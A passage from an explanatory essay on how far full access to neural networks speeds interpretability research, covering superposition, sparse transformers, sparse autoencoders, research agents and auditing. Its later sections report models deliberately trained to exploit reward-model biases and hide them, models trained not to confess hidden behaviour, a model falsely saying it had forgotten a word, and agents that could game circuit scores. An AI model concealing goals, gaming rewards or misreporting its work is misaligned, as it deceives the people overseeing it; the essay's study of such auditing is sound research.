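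The other reason is that neurons in brains have far fewer connections. Suppose a neuron's output should depend on whether a tree is in view. In an artificial network, the neuron can take input from every neuron in the previous layer, so the tree signal can be spread over fifty of them. A neuron with only a few incoming connections can get a clean signal only if one or two neurons represent "tree". The essay suggests training artificial networks to have few connections, which researchers at OpenAI later did.

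Location is also a better guide to function in brains than in artificial networks. Neurons with similar preferences often sit close together, and regions such as the substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, do much the same job in the same place across people and even across species. Retraining an artificial network from a new random start, however, may put a function somewhere else. In another forum debate, a participant who had studied the brain for years gave this difference as the main reason to think brains are more interpretable. Others replied that the brain's ancient fixed parts probably contribute least to intelligence, and that the cortex is much more flexible. The first participant thought people overrate that flexibility, because most long-range wiring is set before birth and later changes are small and local.

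Mineault and colleagues cautiously agree, saying that work on superposition suggests representations are denser and more tangled in artificial networks than in the brain. One reason may be limited capacity. The largest language models had at most a hundredth as many weights as a human brain has synapses, yet they were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Mineault and colleagues also note that neurons with mixed responses are "ubiquitous in the brain", where mixing is useful because it lets the same neurons represent more. The difference is therefore one of degree, and biologists who record from single neurons in the cortex face some of the same confusion as people who look at single units in a language model.

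### Modules that appear by themselves

Some networks learn to handle different tasks in separate parts, even when their training doesn't push them to. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes an experiment by Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen. Brain scans show that parts of the visual cortex respond more to faces than to other objects, but nobody knew whether this specialisation is innate or learned. Her team trained a network with more than 100 million weights to recognise 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities, then disabled parts of it.

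Removing some units damaged the network's performance only on faces, and removing others damaged it only on objects. Damage to an early layer, which deals with simple shapes, hurt both tasks equally. The network therefore shared early processing between the tasks and separated the later stages, much as a brain seems to. Dobs concludes that a system specialises when it has to do two tasks well.

The team then tried food as a control. They expected no separation, because nobody had found a food area in the visual cortex. The network separated food anyway, and other teams have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food.

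This is better evidence than a list of units that respond only to faces, because removing units tests whether the network uses them. Even so, a unit could matter only for faces because telling 1,700 celebrities apart puts more strain on some general-purpose part, just as the "Donkey Kong transistors" mattered only for one game. The food result makes this less likely, because it led to the right prediction about the brain.

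Dobs's team also chose tasks they could tell apart in advance. A language model learns thousands of overlapping skills from one stream of text, and the evidence for modularity there looks weaker. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0 and 35 per cent of the units in language models respond to a single concept, depending on the model and how strict the criterion is.

### How superposition hides the parts

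Superposition can make a network look tangled even if its computations are fairly separate. The two-unit network that registered two switches and a fire alarm showed that features can crowd together. A slightly better arrangement shows why training favours crowding. Let the two units store three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1 as (1, 0)
- feature 2 as (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 as (−0.5, −0.87)

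To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

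The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, and at half strength when it appears with another. If each feature occurs independently in one input in a hundred, two of them coincide in only about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that gave each of its two units one feature and ignored the third would fail on one input in a hundred. Training lowers the average error, so it favours packing all three features into the two units.

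Large networks have much more room for this. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 units typically overlap by only about 3 per cent, so the network can represent far more than 1,000 features with little interference. Each such feature is spread thinly across nearly every unit, so every unit carries a little of very many features.

Modules are hard to find when features share units. Suppose feature 1 matters only for French grammar and feature 2 only for computer code, but the layers that handle each subject read from the same two units. A map of the units would show French and code as closely connected, giving a low modularity score, while a map of the features would show two separate systems. Removing unit 1 would damage both subjects, and a researcher could mistakenly conclude that they have something in common. Full access lets researchers record every activation, but they still have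 to find the directions that represent features.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle a network's features after training. The alternative is to change training so that the features don't become tangled.

### Training with most connections switched off

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero:

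1. Training starts with every weight available.
2. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero.
3. The program keeps fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until in the sparsest models about 1 in 1,000 is left.

They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to differ from zero. Spreading a concept over many neurons no longer works well, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. This limit on connections is close to the connection cost in Clune's simulations, in the version that counts connections instead of measuring their length.

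They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a double or a single one. For each choice, a program searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task while it held all the others at their average values. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

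The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. Ten layers in, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation, which determines the closing mark. By comparison, each of the 26 heads in the name circuit contains thousands of weights that Wang and colleagues didn't explain individually.

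Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 100 tokens they average 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The sparse model did get long nested lists wrong, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also make the model add an extra bracket by putting an unmatched one in a comment beforehand. This meets Lindsay's highest standard, a prediction that an experiment confirms, and it suggests that researchers can learn something about ordinary models by studying sparse ones.

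### How far the method goes

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in these models the parts aren't fully separate. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. The researchers think they might have found this circuit without knowing the task. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. More complex behaviours still involve neurons that do several jobs, and the circuits don't fully pass stricter tests than replacing other components with their averages.

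A network with few connections also isn't necessarily modular. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six connections, but the ring's modularity score is at most 0.17, while the triangles' is 0.5. Gao and colleagues measured how many connections each task needs, which doesn't show whether different tasks use different connections.

Computing is the larger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the circuits built for blocks, and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips couldn't close the gap, because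 routing individual weights takes up space on the chip. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the strongest ordinary ones.

Making a model sparser lowers its ability but makes its circuits smaller. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights raises its ability and shrinks its circuits, which partly makes up for the ability lost to sparsity. However, the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small, from 2019, has about 124 million weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists both the scaling limit and the amount of computing needed as problems.

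Researchers could also copy Clune's simulations more directly by penalizing connection length during training. Clune and colleagues mention an early study in which such a penalty made simulated neural networks more modular, but later work with other learning methods didn't reproduce the result.

Since replacing large models with sparse ones is impractical, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they found the component that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar experiment on the ends of lines of code had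 a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

They suggest applying the method to a large model on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusals. That would need much less computation than explaining everything the model does, but researchers would have to decide in advance which behaviours were worth the computation.

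## How much of the advantage does a network's size take back?

Gao and colleagues could describe a circuit in a day because they had trained a small, sparse model for the purpose. The models people use have billions of weights, so even researchers with full access to one still have a great deal of computing and reading to do. They may also have to start again when a company replaces the model.

### Shared weights

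Olah counts about 1,000 neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, compared with 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. The network's count is that low because copies of a neuron that share weights count as one. Suppose a unit computes its value from a patch of nine pixels, using nine weights. The network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so a grid of 112 by 112 positions holds 12,544 copies of one detector. A researcher who understands one copy understands them all. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah estimates that weight sharing reduces the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more.

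This comparison is a little unfair to biologists, because it counts a repeated detector once in the network but counts every neuron in the brain, and biology has repetition too. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* likens shared weights to the repeated segments of an animal's body and points out that an organism has many cells with the same DNA. The 45,669 fly neurons that Lappalainen and colleagues modelled belong to only 64 types. Neurons of one type in the human cortex aren't exact copies, so studying one isn't enough, but the real gap must be much smaller than 150,000 to one.

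Transformer language models also share weights across tokens, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens makes 1,024 copies of each neuron. Kramár and colleagues' count of 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla therefore comes down to about 2.6 million different neurons, which is still too many for anyone to study one by one. The table shows how long someone working 2,000 hours a year would need to spend one minute on each item.

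| What there is to read | Number | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in InceptionV1's early layers | 1,000 | 2 days |
| Neurons in Chinchilla | 2.6 million | 22 years |
| Neurons in GPT-3 | 5 million | 42 years |
| Features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 280 years |
| Neurons in the human primary visual cortex | 150 million | 1,250 years |

By this crude measure, GPT-3 is still 30 times smaller than one area of the human brain. But superposition makes individual neurons the wrong units to study, and the dictionaries of features that researchers study instead have more entries than the network has neurons. Outsiders can't extend the table to the newest closed models because their sizes are mostly secret.

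### What it costs to find the features

The Claude dictionary comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on recordings from a single point halfway through the model. Training minimises

loss = (error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

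where λ sets how heavily the program penalises using features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the features reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Up to 35 per cent was therefore missing, at one point in one model.

More computing reduces the loss, but slowly. The computing needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so going from about 1 million features to about 34 million takes about 32 times as much even if the number of steps stays the same. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cuts it by about the same percentage. If that percentage were 20, halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much computing.

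Rare concepts take the most data and computing to find. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears only ten times in a billion tokens of recordings, which gives the autoencoder very little to learn from. The researchers found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before the concept gets its own feature. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had taken, and called this untenable without better algorithms.

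Some of the error would remain however much compute they used. Suppose a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 1. The program picks the strength a that minimises (3 − a)² + a, which is 2.5. It underestimates every feature by 0.5 and drops any feature weaker than 0.5. Templeton and colleagues knew of this problem, called shrinkage, and believed it did significant harm. They also suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers, so a dictionary trained at one point can't recover them properly.

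In the 34-million dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning they didn't respond to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), published soon afterwards by another team, describes a way to train very large dictionaries with very few dead features. But the dictionaries for Gemma still took a great deal of compute to train, and the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built often predicted a different next token from the original model.

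It isn't clear that the result justifies the resources it takes. According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They still released the second set for Gemma later that year.

### Who reads 34 million features?

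The table's estimate of 280 years includes dead features, which nobody needs to read. Without them, about 12 million features remain, which would take 98 years to read. But some features may only look dead because their concept is so rare that it didn't occur in the sample, and a rare concept could be the one that matters.

Most questions don't require reading the whole dictionary of features. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, because the word is still in its input, but the model answered that it had. Among the features active just before the answer, they noticed one that responds to people facing internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its usual maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget anything. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also worked.

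Finding the feature took one prompt. Templeton and colleagues regard building the dictionary as a one-time effort, after which finding the features for a particular purpose is quick and easy. That seems right when someone already has a suspicious answer to investigate. Reading time is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because they can't tell in advance which features to skip. A single token can have as many as 300 active features, which would take five hours to read at a minute each.

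### Months on one multiple-choice circuit

A minute per feature also assumes that a brief look is enough to understand each one. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would work on Chinchilla, which is almost 600 times larger, with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They spent far longer than a minute studying one small skill.

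They chose multiple-choice questions, for which a smaller model wouldn't do. On a standard test with four options, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, and a version with 7 billion parameters managed 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The smaller model did a little better, at 32 per cent, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. It seemed to know some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues left aside how the large model knows the right answer, and asked only how it gets from the answer to the letter:

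1. They measured how much each attention head and MLP adds directly to the score of the right letter, compared with the average of the four letters. The final scores are almost exactly a sum of the components' contributions, so one run per prompt covers every component.
2. They kept the 45 components with the largest effects, which account for 80 per cent of the total positive effect.
3. They patched all 45 at once, using activations from a question with a different right answer. The model's answers mostly followed the patch.
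4. They sorted the heads by what they attend to. The most interesting group attends to the right letter and copies it to the output.

All of this worked on Chinchilla much as it had on small models. It was harder to explain how those heads recognise the right letter. The signals the heads use to match an answer with its letter fit into three dimensions without loss of performance, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions stand for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. They tested this by changing the prompts. Different punctuation between the options made no difference, as expected. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The signals seem to mix a general idea of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

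The result is a partial explanation of the last few steps of one skill. AI Frontiers describes the study as an intensive, months-long effort. Lieberum and colleagues call this kind of work very labour-intensive, and say the field has become good at finding where information flows in a model but has been slower to work out what that information is. Full access helps enormously with the first task, which Chinchilla's extra size hardly hindered, but much less with the second.

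If explaining each skill took one person three months, the roughly 200 researchers Nanda counted in the field could explain about 800 skills a year. Nobody knows how many skills a large model has, but 800 is unlikely to be most of them.

### Models that keep changing

Biologists still use the worm's wiring map from 1986, but companies keep replacing their language models. Claude 3 Sonnet was only 11 weeks old when Templeton and colleagues published their dictionary, and Anthropic has since replaced it several times. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, picked Claude Opus 4.8 for an experiment because it did best in their trial runs. When they published in August 2026, they were already planning to repeat the work with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

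The damage depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model holds for the next. Suppose they make n findings about each generation of models, and a share r of everything they know survives each change. After many generations, the number of findings that apply to the current model settles at

n / (1 − r)

| Share that survives each new model (r) | Findings that hold for the current model, at 100 per generation |
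|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |

For a mouse biologist, r is close to 1, so knowledge keeps accumulating. For network researchers, the evidence is thin and mixed. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium that didn't fit the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which suggests that detailed findings don't transfer well between models. Lieberum and colleagues call it an open question whether different models use the same algorithm for multiple-choice questions.

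Methods carry over to new models much better than findings do. Patching worked on Chinchilla without much change, and Anthropic's team took only eight months to get from a dictionary for a one-layer model to one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers studying a new model can therefore reuse existing methods, but they have to rerun everything and interpret the results again. How much this matters depends on whether people have to do the interpreting.

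### Letting software do the reading

People who expect fast progress can reasonably reply that experiments on a network are software, so other software can run them. ACDC already does this when it searches for circuits. No program can breed and dissect a mouse by itself. If AI systems also take over the reading, the 280 years could shrink to days. If a language model needed ten seconds to look at a feature's strongest examples and write a label, one copy would take over ten years to label 34 million features, and a thousand copies would take about four days.

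Templeton and colleagues used a language model to check feature labels. They wrote descriptions of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. For each feature, they gave Claude 3 Opus about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it and asked the model to rate how well each text fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They checked some of the ratings by hand. Text that strongly activated a feature almost always fitted its description. But they had picked features with simple meanings to make the rating reliable, so we can't infer from the scores how often automatic labels are right across the whole dictionary.

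A label can also describe only part of what a feature responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an otherwise complimentary forum post about the study, objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, and that the name fits only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A person or program that reads only the top 20 examples will therefore see a tidier feature than the one the model uses. AI Frontiers mentions a 2021 study in which the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an older language model, showed a clear pattern that vanished with a different collection of sentences.

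Estimating the share of labels that are wrong takes little work, even for a large dictionary. If a person checks 400 labels chosen at random, the share that turn out wrong will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure, whether the dictionary has 34,000 features or 34 million. But the sample doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong. If 5 per cent of 34 million are, that is 1.7 million wrong labels. Reading every label to look for them is impractical, because at ten words each and 250 words a minute it would take one person 11 years of full-time work.

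So people will also have to trust software to search the labels and decide which ones deserve attention, which means the software will be doing research as well as reading.

### Agents as researchers

In 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had beaten human researchers at an open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In a second study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train bad habits out of a model, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed and tested training methods and data, using scores on public benchmarks to decide what to try next, and kept the model's general abilities largely intact.

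The agents succeeded on all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't been optimising, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would then finish at 94 instead of 68. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers didn't help. Anthropic was testing its own product, so it would be good to see somebody else repeat the experiment.

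Kirgis and colleagues got a much less flattering result on a different kind of task. They took the research questions from two unpublished submissions to a leading conference and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and rented GPUs to write its own paper on each. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

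The agents handled the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only over a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who were asked beforehand and answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were much like the ones the authors had started with, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small amounts of data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. When reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of designing a better one.

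One of the two papers is close to interpretability research. It looked at how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it received before. The agent searched the model's internal activations for a warning signal, tried six ideas, found that none worked well, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent had full access to the model and used it competently, but it didn't recognize that six failed ideas don't prove much when there are thousands more to try.

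Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or setup.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve and could find out within hours whether an idea had worked, while the agents in the other experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Interpretability involves both kinds of work. Estimating the effects of patches, searching for small circuits and predicting when a feature will be active all have a score, so agents should become very good at them, if they aren't already.

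But a high score can be misleading, because a flexible enough mapping can fit almost any algorithm to a network, and a circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation used. An agent that tries thousands of mappings and ablations and keeps whatever scores best would readily find wrong explanations that look perfect. People would have to choose the test beforehand, and keep some inputs hidden from the agent, as Chen and colleagues did with one of their benchmarks.

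Agents might learn the rest of the job if they had a reliable judge. Kirgis and colleagues had AI reviewers read the drafts, and the main one never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It also raised many of the objections that human reviewers later raised, though it buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If such a reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents to satisfy it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record.

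## Has the study of neural networks in fact moved faster?

Researchers have used full access to study the internals of neural networks for about a decade, which is long enough to check the forecast of faster progress against results. Deciding what counts as a result takes some care, because a feature with a neat label may also respond to other things, and several explanations can fit the same network.

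Correctly predicting a network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried is better evidence of progress. So is changing one part of a network and getting the change in behaviour that the researchers' explanation implies. The hardest test is whether researchers with full access to a network can do a job better than people who only send it prompts and read its answers. This test is also the most relevant to the argument from full access, because if both groups do equally well, the access helped little with that job.

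### From curves to capital cities

InceptionV1 has a family of neurons, called curve detectors, that respond to curved edges. In an early success in 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt these neurons by hand and replaced the trained ones with them. This was a demanding test because nobody can write working weights from a vague description, but curves are simple and people already had a word for them.

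Progress stalled after researchers turned to language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei recalls that in 2021 his colleagues quickly found some basic mechanisms for copying and matching patterns, and a few neurons with clear meanings. Superposition then blocked the work for a while, until several groups found that sparse autoencoders could separate some of the concepts.

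By March 2025, Anthropic's researchers were drawing attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps behind a single answer, for a model the company was selling. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", and its graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To test this path, they suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

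The edit worked, and it would probably have been impossible without access to the activations. The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. Some swaps to places that aren't American states needed a stronger intervention.

Another experiment led to a correct prediction. The researchers asked Claude to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph indicated that Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it reported as the cosine. If so, suggesting a different answer should change its working, and it did. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, Claude found 8 whatever answer they suggested.

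Anyone with chat access to the model could have run that last check by changing the hint and reading the reply. The graph was useful for suggesting the check, but the researchers say they already had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder job.

These are also selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A company trying to explain one alarming answer might therefore have about a one in four chance of getting a useful graph, though this is a rough guide because the prompts weren't a random sample.

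### Searching for a planted goal

Finding a problem that somebody has hidden is closer to what auditors need to do. In an Anthropic exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a bad goal and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. According to Amodei, multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The planted goal involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training text described a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that the text had only described, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was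 trained to exploit.

Amodei presents the exercise as practical experience using interpretability to find flaws. Marks later decided that it proved less than he had thought, because semantic search turned out to be a good baseline. Semantic search finds text by its meaning, so an investigator could look for suspicious passages in the training data without examining the model's activations. Marks concluded that people could understand training data more easily than he had expected. This still requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, even for models with published weights.

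Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model and found a feature for the biases described in the fictional study. The feature was active in all 100 short chats they tried. When they gave the model the same sentences without the chat format, the feature was active for only one, a request for a poem. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
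|---|---|---|
| Starting a verse about the poem it had just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call the emergency number | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best one-word ingredient for soup | Chocolate | Vegetables |

This was a successful edit of a goal that the model had learned to conceal, but not a discovery, since the researchers already knew the goal. Suppression was also less straightforward in the soup example, because most of the push towards chocolate came from other features, which were active in any recipe. Training had apparently built a separate tendency as well.

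One model isn't enough to judge how much access helps in general. *AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, using 56 language models with different kinds of hidden behaviour. The developers trained the models not to confess, then built an AI agent to investigate them with different sets of tools. Some tools examined a model's internals, while others only sent it prompts. The internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with the prompting tools, especially those that used other AI models to write varied prompts.

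In the benchmark, some tools also did well when tested alone but did not make the agent more successful. Part of the problem may therefore be that the agent was bad at using the information the tools gave it. A better investigator might get more out of the same access.

But the test may also have favoured the tools that examine a model's internals. Nanda has warned that planting a behaviour tends to disturb those internals, for instance by making the model represent the planted subject all the time. The feature that was active in all 100 chats fits that description. An unwanted behaviour that a model picked up by accident might leave a much weaker internal signal. If prompting works better than these tools even when the signal is unusually strong, its advantage should be at least as large when the signal is weak.

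Prompting has a different weakness. It can only reveal behaviour that some prompt brings out, so a model that misbehaved only under rare conditions could pass every test. One participant in a discussion with Marks thought that interpretability is worth pursuing because prompting, though it often gives good enough explanations today, may stop doing so.

### A simple probe beats the dictionaries

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, but in March 2025 it published disappointing results from a test of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined whether autoencoders helped with a task that was useful in itself, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

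The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The other method was a probe that could use only a few features from an autoencoder's dictionary.

The team expected the features to help most with unfamiliar prompts. A probe that reads thousands of raw activations can pick up accidents of the training examples, whereas one limited to a few meaningful concepts ought to have less room for that. The experiment used Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter chat model:

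1. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak. Others contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words.
2. They tested them on 1,014 prompts of the same kinds.
3. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes hadn't met.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 would be guessing. A single feature from the dictionary couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat text closed only about half of the gap.

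Smith and colleagues also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. If the reconstruction kept everything relevant, the probe's score wouldn't change.

| Autoencoder | Fall in score, training prompts | Fall, similar prompts | Fall, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

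On unfamiliar prompts, a fall of 0.048 means about fifty mistakes per thousand pairs instead of roughly one. The autoencoder had discarded something the probe needed, but nobody would have noticed from the familiar prompts alone.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also made the linear probe's training fairer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could catch such flaws too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

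Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders divide a model's activity into the right concepts. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argued, probes limited to a few features might not handle unfamiliar prompts much better than ordinary probes do. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that probes using even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten ordinary ones. One possible explanation they list is that "harmful intent", as their datasets define it, isn't a simple combination of a few basic concepts.

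Another test avoids this difficulty by using artificial data whose true features the researchers chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The 65 per cent that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet is also a measure of variation accounted for, so it is weak evidence that their features were the right ones.

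The winning method in the DeepMind result, a linear probe, also depended on full access to the model, although the result is often cited against interpretability. A linear probe reads activations, so customers of a closed model cannot build one. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if it is used only to classify prompts, since nobody learns from it how the model works. That is reasonable if the aim is understanding. The result still supports the value of observability, because one weighted sum of activations did almost perfectly at a job that had looked difficult. A separate program that read only the text of the prompts might also have done well, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

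### Reading words the model hasn't written

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the most striking result of recent months. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model is inclined to use at some point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to write them. It relies on gradients:

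1. At a given layer, the program measures how a small change in the residual stream would change the final layer's activations, for the same token and every later one.
2. It does this for a thousand ordinary texts and averages the results into a single table of numbers, J.
3. On a new prompt, it multiplies the layer's activation, h, by J, and hands the result to the model's own last step, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.

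In symbols, scores = W × norm(J × h), where W is the table the model always uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and norm is its usual rescaling. Averaging over many texts filters out words that an activation happens to lead to in one particular text and leaves those it generally makes more likely.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it just counted. But as it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "injection". "Injection" presumably refers to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read.

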